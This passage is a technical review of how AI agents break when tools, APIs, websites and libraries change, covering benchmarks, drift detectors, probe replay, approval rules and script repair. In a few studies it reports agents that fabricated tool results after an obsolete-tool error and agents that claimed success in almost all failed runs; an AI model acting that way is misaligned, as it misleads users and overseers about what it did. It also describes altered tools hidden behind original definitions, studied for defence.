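| None | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| The key `args` becomes `arguments` | 81.6% | 92.4% |
| `get_adult_cost_by_name` becomes `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` | 66.9% | 90.9% |
| The price tool gets a meaningless name | 66.8% | 79.2% |
| The price tool's old name now belongs to a different function | 40.8% | 64.3% |
| The price tool replies that it is obsolete and names its successor | 48.9% | 88.5% |
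| Some tools swap inputs and outputs | 39.7% | 43.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model depend on exact tool names. Inserting a "1" into one tool's name lowered the model's score by 15 points, although the tool's description was the same. The model trained by reinforcement learning lost less than one point.

The two models differed most when a call returned a notice that the tool was obsolete, along with the name of its replacement. The model trained by reinforcement learning usually switched to the new tool. The other model often made up a result and carried on as if the call had succeeded. Lv and colleagues suggest that it did this because every response in its training examples confirmed the plan. During reinforcement learning, a model that ignored an error lost its reward.

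Neither method prepared the model for tools that had to run in a different order. For instance, one tool took a phone number and returned a place name in training, but took the name and returned the number in the test. Both models tended to follow the old sequence even though the new definitions specified the new one.

Lv and colleagues then altered 30% of the supervised fine-tuning examples with disturbances such as reworded names, unexpected replies and errors that made a task impossible. When a familiar name had a new function, the relative drop in accuracy shrank from 50.4% to 4.1%. When a necessary tool had failed permanently, the share of runs in which the model reported that it couldn't finish rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. These are large improvements, but some of the training disturbances closely resemble the tests. For example, both the training and the test of whether the model would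 give up included errors that made a task impossible.

The experiment tested one small model with a dozen tools, so its results don't show how a large general model would behave. They are consistent with Ishmam and Marino's finding that training a model on one version of a website made it worse at other versions. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own tools should vary their names and descriptions in the training data, or expect to retrain the model when a release changes them.

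### Finding better tools as well as surviving the loss of old ones

An agent can complete every task after an update and still miss a new tool that would do the job in half the steps. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also measures such missed opportunities. It has 1,588 tasks, 397 of them for testing, from 42 domains such as booking artists or servicing farm equipment. A simulated user reveals the details of a request during the conversation.

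The tool set has six successive versions, each with 799 to 892 tools. Each new version adds 110 to 196 tools, retires 120 to 200 and modifies 147 to 176. A new tool may combine several old ones, do part of what an old one did, or be an old one with a new name. Some old tools stay available alongside their replacements, and some descriptions are incomplete or out of date. Everything that was possible in the first version remains possible in the later ones.

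For each task and version, a program finds the shortest path, which is the known combination of tools that completes the task in the fewest calls. An agent that fails the task scores zero. An agent that succeeds scores the length of the shortest path divided by the number of calls it made, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if an update shortens a task from four calls to two, an agent that uses the new tool scores 1, and one that still makes the old four calls scores 0.5.

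Qiao and colleagues average these scores separately for tasks that have just become shorter and tasks that have just become longer. The first average shows whether agents find improvements, and the second shows whether they cope when a convenient tool disappears. Both averages also fall when an agent fails for reasons unrelated to the update, so neither measures adaptation alone.

GPT-5.5 did best, completing 42.3% of tasks when run in Codex, OpenAI's program for coding agents. It completed only 31.7% in the standard set-up, so the surrounding program made a large difference. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 41.7%. Because each model has a single overall score, these figures show how hard the benchmark is, not how much the updates lowered performance.

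The success rule is also lenient because it requires the agent to make every necessary change to the database but doesn't penalise extra ones. For example, an agent that made the right booking but also cancelled someone else's would pass.

In a further test, DeepSeek-V3.2 did better when it received only the relevant tools from the current version. Also giving it the best sequence of calls brought no further improvement. Choosing among old, new and overlapping tools was apparently a bigger problem than planning the steps, which again suggests that long tool lists cause much of the difficulty.

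Qiao and colleagues also tested agents that save skills, which are written instructions distilled from earlier runs. The four existing methods they tested all helped on the first version. On later versions the benefit was uneven, and one method did worse than using no skills on the third and fifth. The researchers' own system, STEWARD, records which tools each skill needs. When a tool disappears, it switches off the skills that need it but keeps them in case the tool returns. STEWARD completed 39.0% of tasks on average, compared with 36.4% for the best of the four existing methods.

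Keeping the skills current brought a smaller gain than one might expect:

| Treatment of skills after the first version | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 33.9% | 39.6% |
| Rebuilt for every version | 34.6% | 39.0% |
| Updated where needed | 36.8% | 40.8% |

Updating the skills improved results by 2.9 points for one model and 1.2 for the other, compared with leaving them alone. Rebuilding everything used more tokens than updating and performed worse.

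### Separating the causes in your own test

A team can adapt the version test for websites to a server update. Four conditions separate the likely causes of a lower score:

| Definitions the model sees | Server that runs the calls | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Normal performance |
| Old, in a second set of runs | Old | Variation by chance |
| New | New | Effect of the update on an agent with current definitions |
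| Old | New | Harm from definitions that the application has stored |

The second row requires extra runs but prevents the common mistake of attributing ordinary variation between runs to the update. If two sets of runs on the old version differ by four points, a three-point fall after the update is weak evidence that the update hurt performance.

If the score falls with the new definitions, the team can restore the old descriptions while keeping the new tools, then hide the new tools while keeping the new descriptions. Hiding tools is also a simple remedy, provided that no task depends on them.

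Each task should again end with a check of the result in the service itself, especially in the fourth condition, where an outdated call can appear to succeed.

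## Detecting changes that affect a running agent

A team can test an agent on a new version of an interface only if it knows that version exists. Teams often don't know when another company changes its service, especially if the change is silent. They can look for changes by comparing tool definitions, validating responses, replaying fixed calls or running known tasks. Each successive method reveals more about how a change affects the agent but generally requires more resources.

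### Comparing tool definitions

An application can save each tool definition and compare it with the current one whenever it connects to the server. The comparison takes almost no computing time and can reveal a renamed parameter before the agent makes a call. But it misses changes to a tool's code when the definition stays the same, as in the DBHub case. When Chen and colleagues hid altered copies of tools behind the original definitions, comparing definitions identified the genuine tool no more often than guessing would.

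Few applications make the comparison. Ameur and colleagues examined eight products that use or scan MCP tools and could determine the behaviour of six. None of the six asked the user to approve a tool again when its input schema began to accept more than before. The code editor VS Code, for example, ties an approval to the tool's name, so the approval remains valid after the schema changes. Vercel's AI toolkit can report any change to a tool's definition, but only if a developer turns this feature on.

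The main drawback of asking for approval after every changed definition is the demand on people's attention. In the 39 server packages that Ameur and colleagues followed over 21 months, it would have meant 2,004 requests for existing tools, including 807 for changes to only a description or title. Some of those 807 changes matter, because a reworded description can change an agent's plan, as in the train search. But a person who has to approve hundreds of harmless edits will probably stop reading them.

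### Compatible updates that let an agent do more

Some backward-compatible updates widen what an agent can do, so ignoring them to save time is risky. For example, Desktop Commander's new `shell` argument lets the agent choose its command interpreter. Suppose a company has a rule that allows only certain commands, written for one interpreter. The same text may do something different in another interpreter, so the rule no longer gives the protection the company wanted, even though old calls still work.

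Of the 580 compatible changes Ameur and colleagues found, 412 (71%) allowed something the old schema had not. Many of these were minor, such as a new filter, so the researchers looked for arguments that decide what an action affects, where data goes or how a command runs. A program flagged 84 changes by searching for argument names that suggested one of these roles. Human reviewers confirmed 66 and found 10 the program had missed, so at least 76 of the 580 changes (13%) widened the agent's powers in an important way.

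All 84 flagged changes came from six servers, and two of those servers accounted for 62. One of the two, the phone-automation server that added arguments to 37 tools, contributed 42. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the packages, the flagged share ranged from 3.5% to 25.2%, so the 13% is an unreliable estimate for MCP servers in general.

Their own rule, SchemaCaps, keeps an approval only if the new schema allows no new values for the arguments that matter. In symbols, let π(S) be the set of values that a schema S allows for those arguments. An approval survives a change from S to S′ only if

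π(S′) ⊆ π(S).

The values include any defaults declared in the schema, so a changed default also prompts a question. Unless configured otherwise, the rule treats every argument as important.

| When the user has to approve a tool again | Requests for existing tools |
|---|---|
| After any change to the definition | 2,004 |
| After any change to the input schema | 1,197 |
| When the new schema allows more (SchemaCaps) | 645 |
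| When old calls may break | 617 |

SchemaCaps makes only slightly more requests than the compatibility rule, but for different changes. It makes no request when an update only narrows what a tool accepts, even if old calls then fail, so it can't replace a check for broken calls. It also makes requests for harmless additions, such as a `priority` field, unless someone has marked them as harmless. Ameur and colleagues did not measure how many of the 645 requests a user would find unnecessary.

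### Calls that wait while the software changes

A tool definition can go out of date between when the model writes a call and when the call runs. For example, an operator might install or withdraw a release while the call waits for a person's approval. This way, a call meant to create a private GitHub repository could create a public one.

Kim and Kang reproduced the problem with a hosted model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an invented tool. The model left out the recipient because the definition gave a safe default. While the call waited for permission, the researchers changed the default and the server announced a new tool list. All 12 delayed calls went to the new recipient. Prompting doesn't solve this, because the model can't choose which release runs its call. In a test with prompts alone, the model filled in safe values, but 9 of 16 completed calls still reached a different release from the one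 whose definition the model had seen.

Their remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, ties each call to the release for which the model wrote it:

1. When the model writes a call, the application saves the definition that the model saw and the identity of the release behind it.
2. The application may also save one successor release. It does so only if a check of the successor's source code shows that this particular call would stay within the approved effects, or if a reviewer has certified the successor.
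3. The call runs on the original release for as long as that release accepts calls.
4. Once the original release has fully retired, the call may run on the saved successor.
5. If neither release is available, the system rejects the call. The model then has to write a new one from the current definition, with a new approval if the application requires one.

The set of permitted releases is therefore A = {e} ∪ S, where e is the original release and S contains at most one successor. The set can shrink, for example if someone revokes the successor, but can never grow. Otherwise, a later decision about releases could change what a person had already approved.

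Kim and Kang tested the rule on six pending calls written for version 1.4.0 of GitHub's server. Three set `private: true` and three left the field out. The researchers then retired 1.4.0, leaving only version 1.3.0, which creates public repositories by default:

| Policy | Explicit calls completed | Calls without the field completed | Public repositories requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run only on 1.4.0 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
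| Allow all calls on 1.3.0 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

This demonstrates the rule with two calls, each repeated three times. It doesn't show how often waiting calls change meaning in practice.

On a single machine, tying a call to its release added about 0.03 milliseconds. On a cluster handling 32 requests at once, the full system ran at 63% of normal throughput. Someone skilled also has to write and review a profile of the code behind each tool. Four such profiles worked unchanged for 29 of 32 releases, and the other three releases needed a person's attention because the code had moved. The operator must also control which release runs a call. Customers of someone else's server usually can't, so writing out important values explicitly is a more practical precaution for them.

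### Validating responses

After a call, an application can check whether the response has the expected fields and types. This catches a missing price or a number that has become text. The check needs no extra calls, but it covers only the endpoints the agent uses. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes a system that fills this gap by calling read-only endpoints every six hours and comparing the structure of their responses with stored schemas. It flags removed fields and changed types for another check.

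False alarms occur when the stored schema is stricter than the service. A shop might return a `discount` field only for products on sale, so a schema based on a few sale items would flag every full-price product as an error. Collecting more examples before marking a field as required reduces the problem.

Validation misses any wrong result that has the right form. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test calendar that had renamed its `attendees` field to `guests`. When an agent sent the old field, the service returned a valid response accepting the call but stored the event without participants. Real services can do the same. SilentProbe, an earlier study that Xu and colleagues cite, found that four of five production endpoints ignored an undeclared parameter. Breaking a rule caused a silent failure for 44 of the 61 rules stated only in the text of the documentation,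 but for none of the 111 rules that a program could check.

A stronger check reads the stored event after the call and compares it with the request. This worked in Xu and colleagues' experiments, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. For a few important actions, such as payments or permission changes, an ordinary program could do the comparison instead of the model.

### Replaying fixed calls

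A probe is a call with fixed arguments whose response is already on record. ProbeID, built by Chen and colleagues, generates probes from a tool's schema and saves the responses when a team first approves the tool. Later it repeats some or all of the calls and scores each difference from 0 to 1, after removing fields that normally change, such as timestamps. It refuses the tool if the average difference exceeds

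s + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m),

where s is the tool's normal variation between identical calls, m is the number of probes and δ is the accepted risk of error. With δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.24 for 32 probes and 0.06 for 512. A few probes can therefore detect a large change, but a small one takes hundreds.

The 7 tools out of 59 (12%) that drifted at unchanged version numbers came to light this way. Chen and colleagues replayed the same calls to read-only tools on 16 published servers eleven times over 77 days, and the drift took several forms:

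- Three weather tools returned different readings and forecasts, which is content drift.
- An AWS tool that recommends documentation pages differed slightly after one day and reached the maximum difference by day 55. The researchers could not identify the cause.
- Three tools changed after the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same version numbers. The installation had probably fetched a different version of a validation library, and the wording of the error messages changed.

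A server's libraries and the service that supplies its data can thus change while its version number stays the same. But not all of the 12% of tools that changed would necessarily have broken an agent. Three of the seven changed only their error messages, and at least three others returned new information, as they were meant to.

False refusals were rare in the controlled tests. ProbeID made none in 269 checks of unchanged tools during an experiment with a working agent. In a separate test of 38 tools on eight servers, it also made none when it used every recorded probe. When it used smaller random samples of the probes, at most 0.1% of the samples led to a false refusal. These rates don't cover months of normal use, because the second check of the local servers came less than half a minute after the first.

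For the final replay of the 59 tools, the researchers limited the rule to 32 probes. It refused four tools, three of which had drifted and one of which had timed out. They don't treat these refusals as a false-alarm rate because nobody had independently judged which changes mattered. The rule accepted the other four of the seven drifted tools. Three of those had only one recorded probe each, too few to justify a refusal, and the fourth varied too much from call to call.

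False alarms can also come from the computer doing the checking. During the 77 days, someone renamed a folder on the test machine, which changed the output of a tool that lists directories. The researchers excluded this case. Harmless updates also cause refusals. In the test with 38 tools, ProbeID refused all 16 tools whose error messages the researchers had reworded. A team would then have to review the change and record new responses.

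Probes miss any change that affects only inputs they don't cover. In the experiment with a working agent, Chen and colleagues replaced four servers with altered copies. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 of 16 tasks without ProbeID and in nine with it. Two tools caused the remaining errors. One calculates a property of a stored matrix, but the probes used invented matrix names, so the original and the altered copy both returned a message that no such matrix existed. Adding real calls from the agent's log to the probes would help with such tools.

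Replaying 512 probes took 0.66 seconds on a local server, while 96 probes of a weather service took about four minutes. Probes also have to be harmless, so a team can repeat a search on the live service but should test tools that send messages or create orders only on a copy it can reset.

### Running known tasks on a schedule

A scheduled task tests the interface, the agent and its instructions together. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system for business chatbots that repeats its tests every day and treats the failure of a previously passing test as drift. The system uses simulated conversations and looks for changes in the language model. Scheduled tasks can detect interface drift only if they run on the real service or on a test account there.

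Such tasks miss changes to features they don't use and changes that come and go between runs. They can also pass when the data is wrong. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with altered servers, the benchmark's measure of task success stayed at 100% even though wrong values had reached most of the tasks.

The usual source of false alarms is the agent's own inconsistency. Suppose a team runs ten tasks every night and the agent normally succeeds at each 90% of the time. The chance that at least one fails on a night when nothing has changed is

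1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If the team instead reruns each failed task twice and raises an alarm only if all three runs fail, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 1% per night, assuming the runs are independent. A change that makes a task impossible still raises an alarm on the first night. But a change that lowers the success rate on one task from 90% to 50% raises an alarm on only one night in eight, so the team should also track the average success rate over several weeks.

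The test agent should have the same memory and saved skills as the working agent. A fresh agent reads the current definition, so it may pass every test while the working agent repeats an outdated call.

### Why saved skills and remembered calls go stale

A skill file is useful because it contains details specific to one version of a service, such as a parameter name, an address or the order of steps. When the service changes, the file stays the same, and the agent can still load it with no sign that anything is wrong. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) examined skills for 57 software projects across 105 releases. Every release made part of the existing skills obsolete, with a median of 92 outdated lines. The researchers selected these releases, so the result doesn't show that every update has this effect.

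Remembered calls have the same weakness. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, warns that outdated memories can be worse than none, and Xu and colleagues tested this directly. Their agents first completed a task with a small calendar, task list or mail service, then got a similar task on the same version or a changed one. Other agents got only the second task. Across six models, these were the success rates:

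| Documentation | No experience | Experience of the current version | Experience of the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't explain what a number means | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

Experience helped as long as the service stayed the same, particularly when the documentation left out details such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. After a change, experience did more harm than good. At most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation before their first attempt to change anything, whether their experience was current or not. Many copied the old field name even though the definition they had contained the new one. With complete documentation, agents reported success at the end of 347 of the 348 failed runs. Telling the agents that the service had been updated barely helped.

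Xu and colleagues designed the services to accept every outdated call, so these results apply to silent changes.

Memory can help or hurt an agent after a change. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) measured how often agents called outdated commands after a quarter of the commands changed. Persistent memory reduced these calls from 3.67 to 2.05 per task for Qwen 3.6 27B, but raised them from 2.38 to 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The effect probably depends largely on whether the agent replaces old entries, since memory can store new commands as well as old ones.

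### Checking a skill's assumptions

*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, found that current systems mostly lack any way to detect drift before a skill fails. One difficulty is that a skill may contain dozens of addresses and version numbers, most of which don't matter. For example, the withdrawal of version 2.1 of a package breaks a skill that has the agent install that version, but probably doesn't affect a skill that only includes a comment that someone tested it with version 2.1.

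*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats the assumptions that a skill needs as a contract with its environment. Its monitor, SkillGuard, uses fixed patterns and a language model to record each assumption's type (such as an address or a setting), its value, the passage where it appears, and its role, which is either operational or incidental. SkillGuard raises an alarm only if a change affects an operational value.

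DriftBench, the benchmark built to test it, has 880 pairs of skills and possible changes. In 281 pairs, the change breaks an assumption. A language model proposed 174 of these changes, and the other 107 are real, taken from software registries and changelogs. The other 599 pairs contain no harmful change: 49 are identical, 300 differ only in formatting, and 250 contain a changed value that doesn't affect the skill.

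| Method | Drifts detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the text | 30% | 0% |
| Scanning for new package versions | 11% | 10% |
| Checking every address and version mentioned | 30% | 40% |
| SkillGuard with its best model | 76% | 0% |
| Running the skill in a complete environment (simulated) | 100% | 0% |

SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599 harmless pairs, so the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate has an upper limit of 0.6%. For the 250 pairs with a changed value, the hardest part of the test, the upper limit is 1.5%.

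The detection rate is less certain, since it ranged from 24% to 62% with the other four models. The 76% also appears to come from far fewer than the full 281 drifts, because the published breakdown by type covers 42 cases, of which SkillGuard detected about 32. It found all eight changed addresses and version numbers but only three of five schema changes. SkillGuard also received a description of each change in this test, so it only had to decide whether the change mattered to the skill.

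A live test on 49 real skills, without those descriptions, was harder. SkillGuard caught 12 of the 22 out-of-date skills (55%) and raised false alarms on two of the 27 current ones. Reviewers later decided that both false alarms were genuine drift, but one was a redirected documentation page, which Fan and colleagues give as an example of a change that may be harmless. SkillGuard is therefore a useful first filter, but a skill that passes still needs an occasional real run.

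### Diagnosing one failed run

In an invented example based on the calendar experiment, an agent schedules a meeting with Grace and Erin and reports success, but neither receives an invitation. The agent scheduled similar meetings last month without trouble. Its log contains the tool definition given to the model, the call, the response, and the model and server versions.

The team first opens the stored event and finds no participants, so the invitations didn't simply get lost in the post. The log shows that the agent sent both names in a field called `attendees` and that the service accepted the call. The team then uses a test calendar for the following checks:

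1. **Send the recorded call again, an hour later and the next day.** If the participants now appear, the service probably had a temporary fault. Here the event is still empty.
2. **Send the same call with other participants.** If they appear, the content has changed, perhaps because Grace and Erin have new addresses. Here the event is empty again.
3. **Write a call from the current documentation.** The documentation lists a field called `guests`, and a call with that field stores both participants. Since the log shows that `attendees` worked last month, the interface has changed.
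4. **Look at the definition that the model saw.** If it still listed `attendees`, the application had given the model outdated information. Here it listed `guests`, so the agent had the right name and used the wrong one.
5. **Run the agent several times with and without its memory.** Here it succeeds only without, so the remembered call misled it.

If the agent had failed both ways, the team should have tried an earlier version of the model, because a provider can change a model without notice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers checked 189 model endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, though the providers they contacted did not confirm them.

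With a single cause, the checks usually give these results:

| Cause | Recorded call, sent later | Recorded call with other data | New call from current documentation | Same kind of call last month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Works | Works once the outage ends | Works once the outage ends | Worked |
| Changed content | Fails | Works | Fails with the old data | Worked |
| Changed interface | Fails | Fails | Works | Worked |
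| Agent error | Fails | Fails | Works | Would have failed |

The last column distinguishes a changed interface from a simple agent error, so a team needs to keep logs of both successful and failed runs. The calendar failure happened because the service renamed a field without rejecting the old name, and because the agent copied its old call instead of following the current definition.

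## Repairing scripts, saved skills and client code after a change

To repair the calendar agent, the team only needs to delete the remembered call. The model then has nothing outdated to copy and should follow the current definition. A saved script can't adapt, because no model reads the page while the script runs. Many teams still use scripts because they cost little to run.

### Reading the page or replaying a script

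When an agent reads the page at every step, each step adds the cost of a model call. Chundru (2026), in *Agentic Compilation*, estimates the cost of collecting five fields from each of 500 online profiles. With 20,000 tokens per page and one call per field, an agent processes 50 million tokens, which costs about $150, or about $15 with heavy caching. If a model instead writes a script once, that costs at most $0.10, and the script then runs 500 times without a model.

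Chundru works for an automation vendor, and the estimate assumes that the script never breaks. If each repair takes $0.10 of model use and ten minutes of a $60-an-hour engineer's time, it costs $10.10. The agent costs $0.30 per profile, so one repair costs about as much as 34 agent runs, or 340 with caching. An hourly script reaches 34 runs in a day and a half, but a monthly one takes almost three years, and the site will probably have changed by then.

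Saved steps also help less when tasks vary. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, compared a plain agent with three agents that save material from earlier tasks. AWM saves written workflows, ASI saves short programs, and ReasoningBank saves advice drawn from successes and failures. These are the results on four WebArena sites with Gemini 3 Flash:

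| Agent | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, up to 15 steps | 44.8% | 73,600 |
| AWM, up to 10 steps | 39.3% | 99,300 |
| ASI, up to 10 steps | 41.0% | 107,300 |
| ReasoningBank, up to 10 steps | 39.3% | 82,600 |

The plain agent had more steps but used fewer tokens, because the others also used tokens to write, check and reread their saved material. With only 10 steps, it averaged 41.4%, about the same as ASI. It also did best with the two other models tested. The sites didn't change, so these results don't measure drift. They also don't rule out scripts for a company that could write one once and reuse it for thousands of runs of the same fixed task.

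ASI's programs can fail even without a redesign. They refer to page elements by their numbers in the accessibility tree, which the browser software reassigns as the page changes. If a program's first action reloads the page, element 39 may be a different control or no longer exist. The program then stops or clicks the wrong thing, whereas an agent that reads the page before each action sees the new numbers.

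### How many selector changes are real repairs

Software testers were dealing with broken selectors long before agent developers were. A 2016 study, cited in *ReproBreak* (Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues, 2026), attributed 73.6% of 1,065 broken web tests to fragile selectors.

Santos de Moura and colleagues looked for selector edits in 359 open-source projects and checked 580 edits from the four projects they could get running. For each edit, they put the old selector back into the updated test and ran it. The test failed in 449 cases (77%). In the other 131, the old selector still worked, so the developers had changed it as a precaution. One project accounts for 258 of the failures, and the failure rate across the other three is 62%. The method counts an old selector as working if it finds the wrong element and the test still passes.

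The dataset lets researchers insert a proposed repair and see whether the test passes, but it includes no repair rates. Published rates for repairs by models are hard to apply to redesigns. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026) reports that a model recovered from 67% of errors that would have stopped a script with fixed steps, but redesigns are only one cause of such errors.

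Some repairs don't need a model. In a demonstration in *Beyond LLM-based test automation* (2026), a program received a selector that matched nothing on a shop's page. It worked through a fixed list of ways to identify elements and found a working selector in less than a second. The demonstration covered only one planted failure, so it is weak evidence of how often the method works.

### How a script hands over to a model

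A mixed design uses a script for normal runs and calls a model only when a check fails. Several systems contain parts of this design, which together give the following procedure:

1. **Check the page before and after each action.** *ReUseIt* (2025) derives these checks from failed runs. If an earlier run failed because a menu was closed, the workflow checks that the menu is open before it continues.
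2. **Try the known alternatives.** ReUseIt also stores fallback actions from successful runs. A retry costs little and may be enough if the page was just slow.
3. **Ask a model for a new selector.** The model receives the current page and the purpose of the failed step. In Chundru's proposal, which has no test results yet, the model may replace the selector but not the order of the steps.
4. **Test the new selector and save it.** The system in *Rehearsed Multi-Agent Live Product Demonstrations with Real-Time Voice Question Answering* (2026) puts new selectors at the front of its list and keeps the old ones as fallbacks. It rehearses the whole script up to three times, stopping once 95% of the actions work.
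5. **Continue from the failed step.** TESSARA, a system by Dhulipala (2026), in *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing*, rewrites the script only from the failure onward. It avoids going back past steps such as submitting a form, since repeating them could place a second order.

Keeping old selectors as fallbacks is useful during an A/B test, when the old page may return the next day. It is risky if a selector depends on position. For example, `#blog > a:last-child` finds the last link in a blog section regardless of what that link does, so it can match the wrong element without raising an error.

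The design handles moved and renamed controls better than it handles changes to the sequence of steps. If a shop starts asking for a postcode before it shows prices, a new selector for the price won't help. The model has to add a step, which is closer to writing a new script. Storing a plan that doesn't depend on the layout, as TimeTraj does, would make that easier.

### When a repair finds the wrong element

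Suppose a script reads the price of a kettle from a shop's page. The page shows a single price, £45, in a `span` below the product's name. The shop then redesigns the page and puts the kettle on sale. The new page shows £45 crossed out below the name and £35 in bold beside the "Buy" button. Both elements have new class names, so the script's selector finds nothing.

A common kind of repair program looks for the element most similar to the lost one. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes one such tool, Similo, which compares elements by appearance and structure. A simple version of this method might compare three features:

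| Feature of the old price | Crossed-out price | Sale price |
|---|---|---|
| In a `span` element | Yes | No |
| Below the product's name | Yes | No |
| Text is "£45" | Yes | No |

The crossed-out price scores highest on every feature, so the repaired script reports £45. That value passes a check that the result is a positive amount in pounds, and the script saves the wrong selector for all later runs.

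A script should store the purpose of each step as well as its selector. If the stored purpose is to read what a customer pays now, a model repairing the step would probably choose the sale price. It might still pick the price of a different item from a list of related products, so the team has to test the repair.

### Repairing learned web skills

Learned skills are scripts that an agent writes from its own successful runs. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested four ways of learning them on 355 tasks in GitLab, Magento and WordPress. The agents learned skills on one version or theme of each system, then attempted matching tasks on another. ASI, one of the four methods, completed 53.7% of tasks on the original version and 41.8% on the changed one. When the researchers added pop-ups that blocked clicks, its success rate on the changed version fell to 15.8%.

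Broken skills explain only a small part of the 12-point drop between versions. On the changed version, ASI's agents called a saved skill about once every ten tasks, and 13.5% of those calls failed, which is between one and two failed calls per 100 tasks. The agents probably found the new pages harder in general, or had fewer chances to use their saved skills.

Chen, Zhou and Li left the skills unchanged and improved the choice of actions. At each step, their method considers up to two candidate actions and checks them against the current page. It raised ASI's average success with GPT-5 mini from 37.9% to 41.3%. The gain was 6.6 points on the original version with pop-ups, but only 0.5 points on the changed version without them. Success also rose 3.9 points where nothing had changed. The method appears to improve the choice of actions in a way that helps with interruptions, but it does little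 to help agents handle a new version.

*SCAFFOLD* (2026) describes adding a skill that closes blocking pop-ups. Failures caused by these pop-ups fell from 6.1% to 2.3% of runs, but overall success on WebArena rose by only 0.9 points.

Other systems do repair the stored skill. *DRIVE* (2026) describes patching the part of a skill whose selector no longer works and removing skills that have become invalid. *ContractSkill* (2026) keeps the repaired skill outside the model, so the fix lasts beyond the current run and other models can use it.

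SCAFFOLD withdraws any skill that succeeds in fewer than 60% of its last 20 uses, then relearns it from new runs. This avoids discarding a skill after one unlucky failure, but a skill that had always worked must fail nine times after a redesign before the system withdraws it. For a skill that submits orders or payments, a team would want a much stricter rule.

Repairs triggered only by failures also miss silent changes, which may leave no error log, as *Repo2Skill-Evo* points out. Checks on a skill's assumptions, like those tested in DriftBench, can trigger a repair earlier.

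### When new documentation conflicts with training

Code that calls an API or a software library also needs repair after a change. Developers can give a model the new documentation and ask for new code, but the model may still use the old interface because it may have seen thousands of examples of it in training and only one description of the new one.

In April 2026, Ashik, Wang and colleagues measured this conflict in *When LLMs Lag Behind*. They collected 270 updates from popular Python libraries: 45 deprecated functions with replacements, 128 modified functions and 97 new ones. They then asked eleven models to write a short example of each update. They chose models whose training data ended before December 2023 and library versions released after that, so most of the changes should have been new to the models.

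The researchers first asked whether the code used the update at all, even incorrectly. They then ran only the examples that did:

| Information given to the model | Used the update | Ran without error, among those |
|---|---|---|
| Short note about the change | 74.6% | 42.6% |
| Note and full documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% |

Multiplying the two columns suggests that about 32% of all examples both used the update and ran when the model had only the note, compared with about 62% when it had the full documentation. Even with the documentation, more than a third of the examples were unusable.

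Modified functions were the hardest. With full documentation, only 58.2% of the examples that used such an update ran. A familiar name with slightly different parameters probably triggers the old usage more strongly than a new name does. The renaming of Stripe's `delay_days` is this kind of change.

Models can also call the wrong function when a new name resembles an old one. When the task was to use NumPy's new function `numpy.unique_values`, GPT-4o mini called the older `numpy.unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`. The mistake is harmless here because `numpy.unique` still exists, but it would break the program if the old function had been removed.

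Asking the models to reason first and then check their own code raised the share of their code that ran from 66.4% to about 74% (the reported improvement of 11.33% is relative). Ashik and colleagues classified the remaining 781 examples that used the update but failed to run. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of the failures, but 47.9% had nothing to do with the update and were mostly ordinary programming mistakes. The low success rates therefore partly reflect weak programming. All eleven models are now old, so current ones would probably do better.

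A team with access to a model's weights can try editing them so that the model writes code with current functions instead of deprecated ones. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten ways of doing this on three small code models. The most effective, AdaLoRA, got the models to use the new functions but also changed their answers to unrelated requests. Restricting the edits to layers that mattered mainly for the function being replaced reduced this side effect considerably. Customers of a hosted model usually can't make such edits.

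A simpler method searches the model's code for deprecated names and substitutes the current ones. This can introduce errors because a replacement may behave differently. For instance, PyTorch replaced `torch.svd` with `torch.linalg.svd`, which returns one of its three matrices transposed. If the matrices are square, a program with only the name changed may run normally but compute the wrong result.

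Sometimes a team knows only that a test fails after a library upgrade. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) presents BBCFixer, which runs the failing test with the old and new library versions and compares what each call returns. It uses the differences to find the function that probably caused the failure, then gives the model only the relevant part of the library's changes. On 100 cases in Python and JavaScript, BBCFixer raised the average pass rate by up to 17% over a plain agent and reduced the steps per successful repair by up to 27%. It works only if the project already has a test that reveals the problem.

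### Updating only the affected tools

An MCP server often passes an agent's calls on to an ordinary web API. When the API changes, the server's tools have to change too. Regenerating the whole server from the API's new specification is simple, but it overwrites any code developers have added, such as logging or security checks.

Pujara, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *DeltaMCP*, regenerate only the tools that a change affects. Their system starts with the server's code and two versions of the API's OpenAPI specification, which is a machine-readable description of its endpoints. It works as follows:

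1. A program fills in all cross-references in both specifications and compares them. For Microsoft's Azure services, the differences could exceed 500,000 tokens, far too much for the small models that the researchers used.
2. The system splits the differences by endpoint and pairs each with the code of the corresponding tool.
3. A model trained on more than 2,000 such changes rewrites that tool.
4. The system inserts the new code into the server and leaves the other tools alone.

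If Stripe renamed `delay_days` in its specification, this system would rewrite the balance-settings tool and leave the tool for refunds as it was.

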